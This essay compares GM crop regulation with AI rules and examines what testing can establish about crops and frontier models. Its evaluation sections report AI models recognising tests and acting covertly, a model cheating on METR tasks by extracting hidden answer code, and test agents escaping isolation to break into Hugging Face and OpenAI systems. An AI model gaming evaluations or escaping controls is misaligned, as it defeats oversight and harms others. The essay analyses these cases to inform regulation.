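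Henry Miller, who used to run the biotechnology office of the US Food and Drug Administration, uses the $35.1 million figure in *Tales of Woe* (2019) to argue that regulation has priced universities and small firms out of the market. He notes that commodity crops such as maize, soy and cotton make up more than 99 per cent of GM crops, and considers the cost of regulation the main reason. These crops also have by far the largest seed markets, so companies would probably have started with them under any rules. But a fixed cost of $35 million is easier to recover on maize than on papaya, and it would matter most for crops that poor farmers grow and companies have little reason to develop.

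Argentina provides a partial test. Since 2015 its regulators have decided case by case whether a gene-edited crop counts as GM. Brookes and Smyth (2024), in *What is (risk) appropriate regulation of gene editing technology?*, report that gene-edited products there reached the market much faster than GM crops had, and that small firms and public institutes led the work and developed a wider range of traits. This is what Miller would predict. But gene editing is also a cheaper technique, so the lighter rules cannot explain all of these results.

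Brookes and Smyth also cite an estimate that regulating a gene-edited crop like a GM crop would add nine years and $14.5 million. The estimate comes from a survey of experts, reported in a paper with the word "overconfidence" in its title. Brookes's consultancy has received industry money for its work on GM crops. The delay probably matters more than the money, because a small company with a single product may not survive it.

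Some other figures in this debate are weaker. Ludlow and colleagues write that the EU's share of the world's agricultural research spending fell from a third in 1995 to under 8 per cent in 2014, and blame precautionary regulation. The web page they cite, published by an industry association, is about research into chemical pesticides, and a fall in that research would be weak evidence about the effects of GM rules.

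### The argument over rules based on method

Miller thinks the original mistake was to regulate a technique. In the 1970s the US National Institutes of Health issued guidelines for research that used recombinant DNA, the laboratory method of joining genes from different sources. They required approval for releasing any organism made this way but, like the later EU law, did not cover older breeding methods. Miller relies on a 1989 report by the US National Research Council, which concluded that crops made with the new methods should pose no different risks from crops with similar traits made by older ones. The report added that the newer methods are more precise, so users know better which traits they are introducing. If that is right, the breeding method is a poor guide to danger, and a rule based on it will require review of safe plants while exempting some risky ones.

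Ludlow and colleagues add that method-based rules did not relax as they should have. The first guidelines followed a 1975 conference at Asilomar in California, where scientists sorted experiments into tiers of risk. National authorities revised their guidelines many times as they learned more. But no country has relaxed its rules for GM organisms to match those for conventional breeding, even though governments have carried out more than 4,400 risk assessments of GM crops. Ludlow and colleagues largely blame the Cartagena Protocol, the treaty that many African governments cited when they delayed approvals. In their sample, 19 of the 49 countries that had joined the treaty grew GM crops, compared with five of the six that had not. They acknowledge that this does not prove the treaty caused the difference. Interest in GM crops could easily have influenced who joined, since a government that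 already wanted GM exports had good reason to stay out.

The history of maize 1507 is the best evidence for the other side. EFSA's early opinions said the remaining doubts could be managed after the crop went on sale, and in 2008 it dismissed eleven independent studies as containing nothing new. After Testbiotech, a German institute critical of GM crops, raised further objections in 2010, EFSA reexamined the maize and estimated that its pollen had about 350 times the Bt protein concentration of pollen from MON810, which produces a different Bt protein. It accepted that, unless farmers took precautions, the pollen could endanger sensitive butterflies and moths, and corn borers could evolve resistance. EFSA still judged the maize unlikely to raise environmental concerns if farmers took those precautions. A faster procedure would have approved it on the basis of the 2005 opinion, without requiring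 them.

This defence justifies a thorough assessment more than it justifies a method-based trigger. The concern with maize 1507 was that it made a great deal of insecticide in its pollen, and regulators could have asked about that under a product-based rule too. Their questions were largely answered by 2012, so they do not explain why the delay continues.

Sandin, Munthe and Edvardsson Björnberg, in *Technology neutrality and regulation of agricultural biotechnology*, point out that Miller's type of argument combines two complaints, that the EU treats similar plants differently and that it treats GM plants too strictly. A government could treat all plants alike by loosening the rules for GM crops, but also by assessing conventional crops as strictly as GM ones. Munthe has argued elsewhere, on precautionary grounds, for more similar requirements across older and newer farming methods. So someone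 who objects to method-based rules still needs evidence that the risks are small to justify loosening them. The principle that rules should be neutral can't provide that evidence, though safety research provides good evidence for GM crops.

Several AI laws also have a trigger based on method. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if its developer used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train it. California and New York use a threshold of 10²⁶. The amount of computation describes how a developer made a model rather than what the model can do, so Miller's objection partly applies. But computation is a better guide to risk than gene insertion is, because models trained with more computation have generally been more capable, whereas inserting a gene does not generally make a plant more dangerous. As developers learn to get more from the same amount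 of computation, however, a fixed threshold will miss some dangerous models and catch others that have become ordinary.

Under the AI Act, a developer whose model is above the threshold can argue that the model does not pose systemic risks. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing such risks, or change the threshold. A company with a transgenic maize has no comparable way to show that its crop should fall outside the GM law.

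### What current AI rules require

The AI Act, the law that opponents most often compare to the GM rules, does impose duties before sale. It lists high-risk uses, such as screening job applicants or assessing creditworthiness. A company that sells a system for such a use must manage the system's risks, document it, provide for human oversight and carry out a conformity assessment, a check that the system meets the legal requirements. For most listed uses, the company does this check itself and then registers the system in a public database, without needing an official's approval.

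Some AI systems are exceptions and do need approval before release. If AI is a safety component of a product that already needs outside certification, such as many medical devices, an independent body must examine it before sale. Some biometric systems also need an outside assessment, which a public authority carries out if the police or immigration authorities will use them. These exceptions cover a small part of the market, and governments don't vote on individual products.

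Developers of general-purpose models must document them, publish a summary of the training data and have a policy for complying with copyright law. If a model poses systemic risk, its developer must also test it, reduce the risks, secure it against theft and report serious incidents. The developer can release the model without waiting for permission, though the Commission can later ask the developer to restrict or withdraw it.

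California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, mostly requires disclosure. Large developers of frontier models must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and, by the time they release each new model, a report on it. They must report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. The law also protects employees who warn about dangers. A company that breaks its plan can be fined up to $1 million per violation, but California does not judge whether the plan is good enough before the model comes out.

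New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version the legislature first passed in 2025 would have prohibited the release of a frontier model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the developer would still have been the first to judge that risk. The final version is closer to California's law and concentrates on published safety plans and incident reports. *NYS commission examining AI impacts on workforce* (WXXI News, 2026) reports that developers have to register with the state from November 2026. Registration would resemble GM approval only if the state could refuse it on the grounds that a model was unsafe.

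Audits, the subject of Illinois's SB 315, add an outside check. They do not keep a product off the market if the auditor only examines whether a company follows its own safety plan. But if the company needed the auditor's approval before release, the auditor would have much the same power as a licensing office, though without the EU's committee votes.

The White House accord of September 2026 is the loosest of these arrangements. Six companies signed it, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. The Associated Press (2026) describes it as voluntary in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. The companies promise internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee.

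| Rule | What triggers it | Approval before release | Political vote on each product | Status in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU GM law, crops for planting | Breeding method | Always | Yes | In force |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Intended use | Only for some products and biometric systems | No | Main duties postponed to December 2027 and August 2028 |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Type of model; computation for the strictest duties | No | No | In force |
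| California SB 53 | Computation and company revenue | No | No | In force |
| New York RAISE Act | Computation and company revenue | No | No | Takes effect January 2027 |
| White House accord | A company's signature | No | No | Voluntary |

None of the frontier-model rules in the table requires an official's approval before release. The third premise therefore fails for them, at least if it means that these rules could cause losses the way the GM rules did. They could still cause losses in other ways, for instance if companies spend heavily on paperwork or delay a release for fear of fines.

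China's rules come closer. Before offering a chatbot to the public, companies there generally have to undergo a security assessment and register with the internet regulator, which in practice decides whether the service can launch. Chinese companies have still released many competitive models. This suggests that requiring approval does not have to stop an industry if the government wants it to succeed and decides quickly. The Chinese system also gives some support to Cochrane's fear about censorship, because the regulator checks whether a chatbot's answers are politically acceptable.

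### Proposals that would work like GM rules

A Hawaii bill that did not become law would have gone furthest towards the GM model. It would have required the state to "adhere to the precautionary principle" and to demand affirmative proof of safety from AI developers. It called for regulation whenever an activity creates a substantial possible risk, even if the evidence for the risk is speculative. This is the strong form of the principle. A new state office would have decided whether and when companies could offer new AI tools to consumers, and the rules would have covered ordinary consumer products as well as frontier models.

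Ronald Bailey, Reason's science correspondent, attacked the bill in the magazine. He said the precautionary principle requires trials without errors, a standard that no technology from fire onwards could have met. He also cited the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky's argument that blocking new things leaves existing dangers in place. Bailey's examples were the medicines, diagnostic tools and safer cars that AI might bring. He concluded that product liability and other existing laws already cover most of what people will do with AI.

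Bailey exaggerates when he says developers would have to prove that their product will never harm anyone. The passage he quotes requires proof of safety, but it also requires the state to balance safety against innovation. However, it sets no standard of proof, so anxious or hostile officials could have kept asking for more evidence, as European governments did with maize 1507. Wildavsky's point is stronger, because the bill, like the GM procedure, would have made officials consider what a new tool might do wrong without giving them a clear duty to consider what people would lose without it.

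Bailey also quotes Thierer's criticism of SB 1047, a 2024 California bill on frontier models. The bill would have created a state division to oversee these models and prohibited developers from releasing any that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Developers would have judged that risk themselves, so the bill was not an approval rule either. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it and signed the milder SB 53 a year later.

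Licensing proposals in Congress are closer to GM approval. In 2023 Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley proposed requiring developers of sophisticated general-purpose models to get a licence from an independent body. Their 2025 bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, would prohibit the release of an advanced system unless its developer took part in a testing programme at the Department of Energy. Such a rule could repeat the GM experience if the agency could ask for more data indefinitely, which is the feature that kept maize 1507 out of European fields. A rule that required the agency to decide within 90 days and give reasons for a refusal would lack that feature.

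Proposals for a pause differ in a similar way. In an open letter in March 2023, the Future of Life Institute asked laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The letter set no end date, but it did name a minimum period and suggest work to do during it. In October 2025, the institute organised a statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely.

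The second condition closely resembles the EU's committee votes. GM crops met something close to the first condition but failed the second for decades, so an opponent of the statement can reasonably expect the prohibition to outlast the danger. The statement's supporters could accept that, because they want a say over a technology they think could end human control, and they may consider public consent necessary even if scientists are satisfied. But then they cannot describe the prohibition as a temporary measure that will end once there is evidence of safety.

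### What AI rules cost companies

The estimated cost of complying with AI rules is much lower than that of GM approval, but the AI figures are forecasts. In its 2021 impact assessment for the AI Act, the Commission expected a company to spend €6,000 to €7,000 to make an average high-risk system worth about €170,000 comply, plus €3,000 to €7,500 to verify compliance. Together, these costs are between 5 and 9 per cent of the system's price, whereas GM approval makes up a quarter or more of the cost of developing a trait. The Commission had an interest in a low figure because it was defending its own proposal.

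The Center for Data Innovation, which is affiliated with ITIF, used some of the same research but reached a far higher figure, predicting that the law would cost the European economy €31 billion over five years. It also predicted that a small company with one high-risk system could pay up to €400,000, mostly to set up a quality management system. Researchers at CEPS, the Brussels think tank that had worked on the original study, objected that the highest costs apply only to high-risk systems, and only at companies that do not already follow any of the required practices. The disagreement is mainly about how many companies would have none of those practices in place. It is also about company size, because setting up a quality management system is a fixed cost that is negligible for a large company.

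This resembles Miller's complaint about crops, and some AI laws try to avoid the problem by exempting small developers. SB 53 applies its main duties only to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue. For such a company, writing a safety plan and reporting incidents is a minor expense. A licence that delayed a release would cost it much more, whatever the fee. A GM trait can stay on sale for decades, as MON810 has, so a two-year delay leaves most of its commercial life intact. A frontier model may be out of date within a year, so the same delay would make most models worthless before anyone could buy them. In this respect, slow approval would be more damaging for AI than it was for GM crops.

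### Rules that outlast their reasons

Someone who finds the current AI laws harmless can still worry about where they will lead. On this view, the main lesson of GM crops is that governments struggle to remove a restriction after the reasons for it have weakened. The EU's treatment of gene-edited crops is a good test of this claim, because the EU did change its position.

After the Court of Justice's ruling of July 2018, the governments did not ask the Commission for a study until November 2019, and the Commission delivered it in April 2021. The Commission proposed new rules in July 2023, according to its own timeline. Negotiators for the Parliament and the governments agreed on a text in December 2025. The governments adopted it on 21 April 2026, according to Food Safety Magazine's *EU Introduces Regulations for Crops Bred Through New Genomic Techniques* (2026), and the Parliament followed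 on 17 June by 431 votes to 201, according to Food Ingredients First's *NGT update* (2026). The rules apply from July 2028, almost exactly ten years after the ruling. The Commission still has to write the detailed requirements for verifying a plant's status, and it only began asking the public for evidence at the end of August 2026.

The change is large for the plants it covers. A plant qualifies for the lighter category if it has a limited number of edits that conventional breeding could also have produced. Último Segundo's *O que são alimentos editados geneticamente?* (2026) gives the limit as 20. Detlef Weigel, a plant geneticist at the Max Planck Institute for Biology, told the outlet he saw no convincing scientific reason to treat such a plant like a classic GM crop. Mute Schimpf of Friends of the Earth accused EU lawmakers of putting the profits of a few biotech giants ahead of farmers'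 rights.

The new EU law on gene-edited plants still depends partly on how a plant was made, although The Brussels Times' *New EU genomic plant law provides for stricter labels* describes it as regulating the final plant instead of the process. Gene-edited plants that tolerate a herbicide or make a known insecticidal substance cannot enter the more lightly regulated category, according to the European Parliament's *Plants obtained by certain new genomic techniques and their food and feed* (2026). A breeder who produces the same herbicide tolerance with chemicals or radiation still needs no GM authorisation. Organic farmers may not use gene-edited plants of either category. The EU still has no comparable route for gene-edited farm animals or microorganisms, according to *Update on Gene Editing in Agriculture in the EU* (Regnault-Roger, Thibier and Pezzotti, 2026).

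The reform also leaves maize 1507 and every other plant with a gene from an unrelated species under the old procedure, although these are the GM crops with 30 years of safety evidence. Gene-edited plants have a much shorter record. The EU relaxed its rules for them because they resemble conventional plants, not because experience with GM crops had been reassuring. So the reform shows that the EU can correct an overly broad rule after a decade, but it doesn't show that the EU lifts restrictions as evidence accumulates.

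The AI Act has changed much faster, becoming looser in some places and stricter in others within two years. It entered into force on 1 August 2024, and an amendment took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before most duties for high-risk systems were due to start. According to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026), the amendment delays these duties until 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. It also bans AI systems that generate intimate images of people or child sexual abuse material.

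The amendment counts against the claim that AI rules will inevitably become permanent, at least for the type of law the EU has now. But it is weak evidence that lawmakers will change AI rules as they learn more about the risks. They postponed the duties largely because the technical standards companies needed in order to comply were not ready, and because companies and governments worried about competitiveness. Lawmakers had learned nothing new about whether AI systems that screen job applicants are safe, since the rules had never applied to those systems. A critic of the AI industry could say that the amendment shows the opposite danger, that lawmakers will back down on a rule before it has had a chance to work.

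Political support probably explains much of the difference. Few European farmers or companies stood to gain much from GM crops, while many retailers and organic producers had built their businesses on avoiding them. AI has the lobbying power and government backing that GM seed lacked, so lawmakers are less likely to leave a useless AI rule in place for 25 years.

An approval rule, however, would change what happens when legislators cannot agree. A law like SB 53 lets companies release their products and adds duties, so the products stay on the market if the legislature is deadlocked. Under an approval rule the same deadlock would keep them off, because companies would need a favourable decision every time. Maize 1507 had a favourable scientific opinion, a court judgment and a proposal from the Commission, and it still wasn't approved.

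## What testing can establish about a crop and about an AI model

The fourth premise is that AI resembles GM crops in the respects that matter. One of these is how much can be learned about a product before millions of people use it. After three decades of research, scientists have good grounds for calling approved GM food as safe as other food, and much of the precedent's force comes from that finding. That force carries over to AI only if evaluators can establish something similar about a model.

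What a test can establish depends partly on what people already know. Following work by Frank Knight and John Maynard Keynes in 1921, many economists use *risk* for cases where people know the odds of each outcome, and *uncertainty* for cases where they can list the outcomes but not assign probabilities to them. An insurer that covers maize against hail faces risk, because it knows the odds from decades of weather records. Officials who wondered in 1999 whether GM sugar beet would pass its herbicide tolerance to wild beet and do lasting damage faced uncertainty. *Knightian Uncertainty*, a paper from Harvard Law School, suggests that AI may also pose problems of uncertainty.

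*Ignorance* means that nobody has even thought of the outcome. Around 1930, chemists developed chlorofluorocarbons for refrigerators and correctly found that they were neither poisonous nor flammable. But nobody tested whether the gases would damage the ozone layer, because no scientist suggested this until 1974.

Tests help most with uncertainty, since researchers know what to look for. The monarch studies of 2001, for example, showed that a danger people had already named was negligible. Talbot Page's rule for restricting a product requires the probability that the product is dangerous, so regulators can't apply it when tests can't provide that probability. They could instead use the maximin rule, which *Knightian Uncertainty* calls tempting, and pick the option whose worst outcome is least bad. But a regulator who followed this rule would give up any benefit, however large, to avoid a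 slightly worse worst case, however unlikely.

### How scientists test a GM crop

Testing a GM maize starts by comparing it with its conventional parent or a close relative, which is nearly identical except for the inserted gene and belongs to a crop people have eaten for thousands of years. The developer grows both in the same fields, along with several ordinary commercial varieties, and measures dozens of nutrients and natural toxins. The EU requires at least eight sites. Statisticians then check whether the GM plant differs from its parent and whether any difference puts it outside the range of ordinary maize. A GM plant with slightly less of a vitamin than its parent raises little concern if many varieties on sale have just as little.

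The new protein has no counterpart in the parent, so toxicologists assess it separately. They feed large doses of the purified protein to rodents and compare its structure with databases of known toxins and allergens. They also measure how fast it breaks down in simulated stomach fluid, because many food allergens resist digestion. No single check can rule out an allergy, but testing has caught at least one danger. In the 1990s the seed company Pioneer put a Brazil nut gene into soybeans to make better animal feed. Blood serum from people with Brazil nut allergy reacted to the new beans, and Pioneer dropped the project. The researchers knew whose blood to test because doctors already knew about the allergy. A protein from a soil bacterium that nobody eats is harder to check this way.

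In a 90-day feeding study, researchers feed one group of rats the GM crop and another group the conventional crop. The study is meant to detect harmful changes that nobody predicted, and it comes closer to doing so than any other test. But it is not very sensitive, because researchers can't raise the dose very far. A toxicologist can give a rat a hundred times the human dose of a pesticide residue, but not a hundred times the human share of maize, because the rat would become malnourished long before that.

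Field trials show whether the plant grows differently, spreads more easily or harms other species. Small plots can miss effects that appear only across a whole farm, so British researchers needed more than 200 fields to measure how GM crops affect weeds.

### How far the safety finding reaches

In 2010 the European Commission published a summary of 50 research projects on GM organisms that the EU had funded over the previous decade at a cost of about €200 million. Drawing on 25 years of such research by more than 500 groups, the Commission concluded that GM organisms are not "per se more risky" than the products of conventional breeding. The public funding partly answers the complaint that companies test their own crops. The words "per se" limit the conclusion to the method, which a breeder could still use to make a harmful plant, as the Brazil nut soybean showed.

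The 2016 review by the US National Academies drew on nearly 900 publications. Besides chemical comparisons and animal experiments, the committee looked at the health of American livestock before and after their feed became mostly GM. It also compared trends in cancer, obesity, diabetes, coeliac disease, autism and food allergies in the United States and Canada with those in Britain and western Europe, where people had eaten far less GM food. It found no sign in these trends that GM food had made people ill.

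Comparisons between countries would miss a small effect, because diets and medical care also differ. The committee acknowledged that many of the feeding studies used too few animals to detect modest differences, and that any new food, GM or not, may have subtle effects that even careful study misses. So the finding is only that approved GM foods have shown no more danger than their conventional counterparts. That comparison is enough to decide whether to sell them.

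It doesn't cover crops not yet developed, or effects outside the diet. The same committee called the evolution of herbicide-resistant weeds a major agricultural problem. No test of GM food could have detected that problem or the loss of milkweed from American fields.

### What evaluators can say about a frontier model

A new frontier model has no conventional parent with a long record of safe use. Evaluators usually compare it with an earlier model that may be only a few months old. They give the model a benchmark, a set of tasks with a scoring rule, or place it in a staged situation and watch what it does. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review by more than 100 experts, concludes that nobody can yet give robust, quantifiable assurances that a model will avoid specific harmful behaviour.

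One reason they give is that many benchmarks do not measure the ability they claim to measure. Another is that good scores do not reliably predict behaviour in real use. For example, when researchers trained models to sound warmer, the models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as giving unsafe medical advice, but their benchmark scores hardly changed. Evaluators also can't think of every use in advance. Some models that had learned to refuse harmful requests complied when a user put the request in the past tense.

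People eat a crop, feed it to animals or plant it, whereas customers may connect a model to tools and data that its evaluators never saw. Even the phrasing of a prompt can affect test results. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) cites work by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) on how readily models flatter users or agree with them. Results differed by 24 percentage points depending on whether the user had phrased the prompt as a question. The paper proposes that evaluators replace general safety claims with narrower ones that state the conditions under which a result holds. Narrower claims would be more honest, but a regulator would still have to decide what to do about the conditions they don't cover.

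Some models also recognise tests. In September 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, published *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*. They trained OpenAI's o3 model to follow written rules against covert actions, such as secretly breaking an instruction. The rate of covert actions in their tests fell from 13 per cent to 0.4 per cent. But the trained model also wrote more often in its reasoning that it might be being tested. When the researchers removed these remarks, covert actions became more common, so some of the improvement may disappear outside tests.

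*Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (2026) expresses the problem mathematically. In a black-box test, the evaluator sees only what goes into a model and what comes out. Suppose that some feature of the input triggers harmful behaviour. It occurs in at most a share *ε* of the test inputs, but in at least a share *δ* of the inputs in real use. The chance that *n* independent tests never include the trigger is then at least

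(1 − *ε*)ⁿ.

If *ε* is one in a million and the evaluator runs 10,000 tests, the chance that none includes the trigger is 99 per cent. If *δ* is one in a hundred, a million real uses would include the trigger about 10,000 times. This can happen even if the model does not recognise the test. The same problem arises when a self-driving car is tested too little in snow, or a crop is never tried in the soil that would reveal a fault. But a model that does recognise a test could behave differently, whereas a maize plant does not make a different protein because it is in a trial. The argument applies only to black-box tests, so evaluators could still learn more by examining a model's internal workings or monitoring it in use.

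Some evidence suggests that evaluators can make their tests realistic. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) reports that models did little better than chance when asked to distinguish ordinary coding tasks in a test from records of real use. However, the two Claude models in the study could pick out the scenarios designed to test whether a model would sabotage safety research. Ordinary tasks are easy to imitate, but a test for rare and serious misconduct has to offer an opportunity for it, which may make the test recognisable. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) warns that models' awareness of being tested erodes trust in some assessments.

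Measuring ability can be just as difficult. METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, uses a measure called the time horizon, which is the length of task that a model completes half the time. The length is how long the task would take a skilled person. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks in June, it detected more cheating than with any public model it had tested in the same way. In one task, for instance, the model extracted hidden code that contained the expected answer. The estimate depended almost entirely on how METR counted such attempts:

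| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as success | Over 270 hours | Not given; beyond the range the tasks can measure reliably |

METR considers none of these a robust measurement. It judged that the model was not far ahead of its rivals based on other test scores OpenAI had shared and on the general trend. OpenAI also had to approve the text before publication. METR says this did not change its conclusions, but warns the public not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

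METR was somewhat reassured that the model misbehaved so openly, because this suggested that OpenAI would also notice worse behaviour. If future models misbehaved much less, METR might become more worried, since those models could have learned to avoid detection. Crop scientists don't have this problem, because fewer sick rats in a feeding study are evidence of a safer crop.

### When agents under test reached real systems

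In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that these were cybersecurity tests, run with reduced safeguards to learn what the models could do. The agents got past the controls meant to keep them off the internet and also compromised parts of OpenAI's own research systems.

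*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face. Many were stuck on test problems that had no solution, and they seem to have attacked mainly to find out how the scoring worked. No human had told them to do any of this. They were wrong about the scoring, and OpenAI says the effort did not raise their scores.

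The investigators, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, spent only six days at OpenAI. There was so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from their report. But the main facts are not in doubt, because OpenAI's own account agrees with them. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) adds that OpenAI missed several signs of trouble. According to OpenAI, one of its teams noticed in late May that agents were exchanging messages and reaching the internet, but the people who handled a related security problem in July did not understand what this meant.

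GM crops have escaped from field trials too. In 2013 a farmer in Oregon found unapproved GM wheat in a field, years after its developer had ended its trials. But pollen and seed spread passively, and a grower can contain them with distance, fences and careful cleaning. A test of an AI agent's hacking ability is harder to contain, because the agent could use that ability to escape.

OpenAI says that an internal research model, which it did not intend to release, was mainly responsible for the attack. A rule that required approval only before public release would therefore not have prevented it. European GM law applies before a crop is sold, because a company needs consent to plant a field trial.

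### A controlled trial with novices

Researchers can test some of AI's dangers much as they test a crop. One common fear is that models could help untrained people make biological weapons. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly divided 153 people with little laboratory experience into two groups. One group had the internet without AI tools and served as the baseline, as the conventional parent does in a crop test. The other had the internet and the leading models of mid-2025, without the usual safety filters. Participants worked alone for eight weeks on tasks that modelled the steps of making a virus from its genetic sequence.

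The AI group did no better than the internet group on the main outcome, which was completing all three core tasks. Four of the 77 people in the AI group succeeded (5.2 per cent), compared with five of 76 in the internet group (6.6 per cent). The AI group had a higher success rate in four of the five individual tasks, though none of these differences was statistically significant among all participants. When Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely. The 95 per cent interval ran from 0.74, which would mean that AI made success less likely, to 2.62.

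This is good evidence against the more alarming claims about the models of that time, which had beaten experts on written biology tests. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. Poor tests can exaggerate a danger as well as miss one. A regulator who relied on the written tests would probably have overestimated how much these models could help a beginner.

The trial can't support a general finding of safety. Hong and colleagues had expected about 19 per cent of the internet group and 40 per cent of the AI group to complete the core tasks. So few participants completed them that the trial would have had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The researchers also warn against treating the result as a worst-case estimate, since the participants were novices and used general models without specialised tools. Successors to those models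 had been released by the time the paper came out in February 2026. By contrast, a 1990s field trial of MON810 still applies to the maize that Spanish farmers plant.

### Two conclusions from the same difficulty

Critics of the GM precedent can argue from this that we have better grounds for trusting GM crops than AI, and they are right. The conclusion that GM food is safe rests on comparisons with conventional food and on decades of use, and no comparable evidence exists for a frontier model in all its uses. Someone who says that the fears about crops proved groundless, and expects the same of AI, is assuming a result that nobody has obtained. In *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation*, Tokson (2024) argues that policymakers should address AI's future risks now, even though these are hard to quantify.

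But a lack of reassurance is not evidence of danger. In 1999, seven European governments demanded proof that GM products had no adverse effect. A regulator who demanded the same proof for frontier models would have to block every model or accept tests that do not establish safety.

Supervised trials of models may not solve this. In a regulatory sandbox, companies try out new products while a regulator watches, and both learn how serious a mistake it would be to allow a harmful product or restrict a safe one. Kaivanto (2025), in *The Precautionary Principle and the Innovation Principle*, considers general-purpose models unsuitable for sandboxes because they have too many uses for anyone to judge this credibly. The case for a pause has a similar weakness, because regulators would know little more at the end than at the start unless a research programme improved the tests.

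Bronwyn Howell, a regulation scholar at the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a free-market think tank, draws the opposite conclusion from the same difficulty. In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence in a World of Uncertainty*, Howell (2024) argues that risk management cannot prevent harms that nobody can know about in advance. In *Regulating AI* (Pethokoukis and Howell, 2024), she compares AI with medicines. She says it is fairly obvious whom a new medicine might harm, and earlier tests give an idea of the safe dose, but nobody knows everything a model can do, and nobody controls what others build with it. She would prefer rules for particular uses, with compensation and insurance for the harm that occurs.

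Howell is right that a list of foreseen dangers does not protect anyone from unforeseen ones and may create a false sense of security. For example, the European Commission's original 2021 proposal for the AI Act sorted AI systems by intended use and had no specific rules for general-purpose models, so lawmakers had to add those rules during the negotiations.

Her objection is weaker against rules that do not depend on a complete list of dangers. AEI's *The Precautionary Principle, Safety Regulation, and AI* (2024) notes that medicines need continued surveillance after approval because nobody can anticipate every effect. Likewise, duties to report incidents and monitor AI models in use are useful because the initial tests will miss some problems.

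She also seems too confident about learning from experience. In the interview she cites 123 harmful AI incidents in 2023 and calls this tiny compared with the number of uses. But if the most important dangers are unknown, we can learn little about them from a low count of familiar harms.

Her best-known example has a similar problem. AEI's *Can AI Regulation Really Make Us Safe(r)?* (2024) recalls the rule requiring a man with a red flag to walk in front of early motor cars. Regulators were guarding against a danger they knew from runaway horses, and the essay points out that people now see carbon emissions as the car's greatest danger. The flag rule could do nothing about emissions, but neither could compensation after the fact, because the harm built up over a century and across the whole world, and no court could trace a flooded house to particular drivers. Insurance has a related limit,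 because insurers set premiums from past losses and have no such record for a danger nobody has imagined. They can still cover it by capping payouts, but victims then bear any loss above the cap.

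## Limited harm and catastrophic harm

The usual objection to the GM precedent is that people can recover from a mistake about food but might not survive a mistake about AI. If that is right, the losses from restricting GM crops are a poor guide to regulating frontier models.

Harm is limited when it affects a bounded number of people, society can recover from it, and someone can compensate the victims. One of the worst food-safety failures linked to genetic engineering fits this description. In 1989, a contaminated batch of L-tryptophan, a food supplement that a Japanese company produced with genetically modified bacteria, made about 1,500 Americans ill and killed more than 30. Researchers still disagree about whether the new bacteria or a change in the filtering caused the contamination. American regulators had the supplement recalled, new cases soon became rare, and the company paid settlements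 to victims.

Catastrophic harm affects a whole civilisation, and recovery is doubtful. In the extreme case, human extinction, nobody would be left to compensate or to learn from the error.

Some harm is limited even though it may be permanent. If the gene from MON810 maize established itself in wild teosinte, farmers might never get rid of it, but the damage would still be limited. Most harm from AI is limited too. A bank whose software wrongly refuses a loan can apologise and pay compensation. So the objection applies only to frontier models and their successors. Lawmakers also use "catastrophic" more loosely. California's SB 53 counts a risk as catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do over $1 billion of damage, and a society can recover from that.

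### How likely a catastrophe has to be

A variant of Talbot Page's test shows how much the size of the harm matters. A government should restrict a technology if

Δ*p* × *H* > *B*,

where Δ*p* is the amount by which the restriction lowers the probability of the harm, *H* is the size of the harm, and *B* is the forgone benefit. Dividing *B* by *H* gives the smallest reduction in probability that would justify the restriction. The table does this for three invented cases, with harm and benefit both in lives.

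| Case | Benefit forgone | Harm if the fear is right | Reduction in probability needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A GM crop, delayed by several years | 1,000 lives | 5,000 deaths | 20% |
| AI, delayed by a year, with some medical benefits | 1 million lives | 8 billion deaths | 0.0125%, or 1 in 8,000 |
| AI, delayed by a year, if it would have prevented every death in that year | 62 million lives | 8 billion deaths | 0.8%, or about 1 in 130 |

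The crop is worth restricting only if the danger is fairly likely. In the second case, AI would save a thousand times as many lives as the crop, but the probability of danger needed to justify restricting AI is 1,600 times lower. That threshold is still below 1 per cent in the third case, which is wildly optimistic.

These figures are reductions in risk, so a rule that barely works is justified only if the total risk is much higher. If a year's pause removed only a tenth of the risk, the total risk would have to be 0.125 per cent in the second case and almost 8 per cent in the third.

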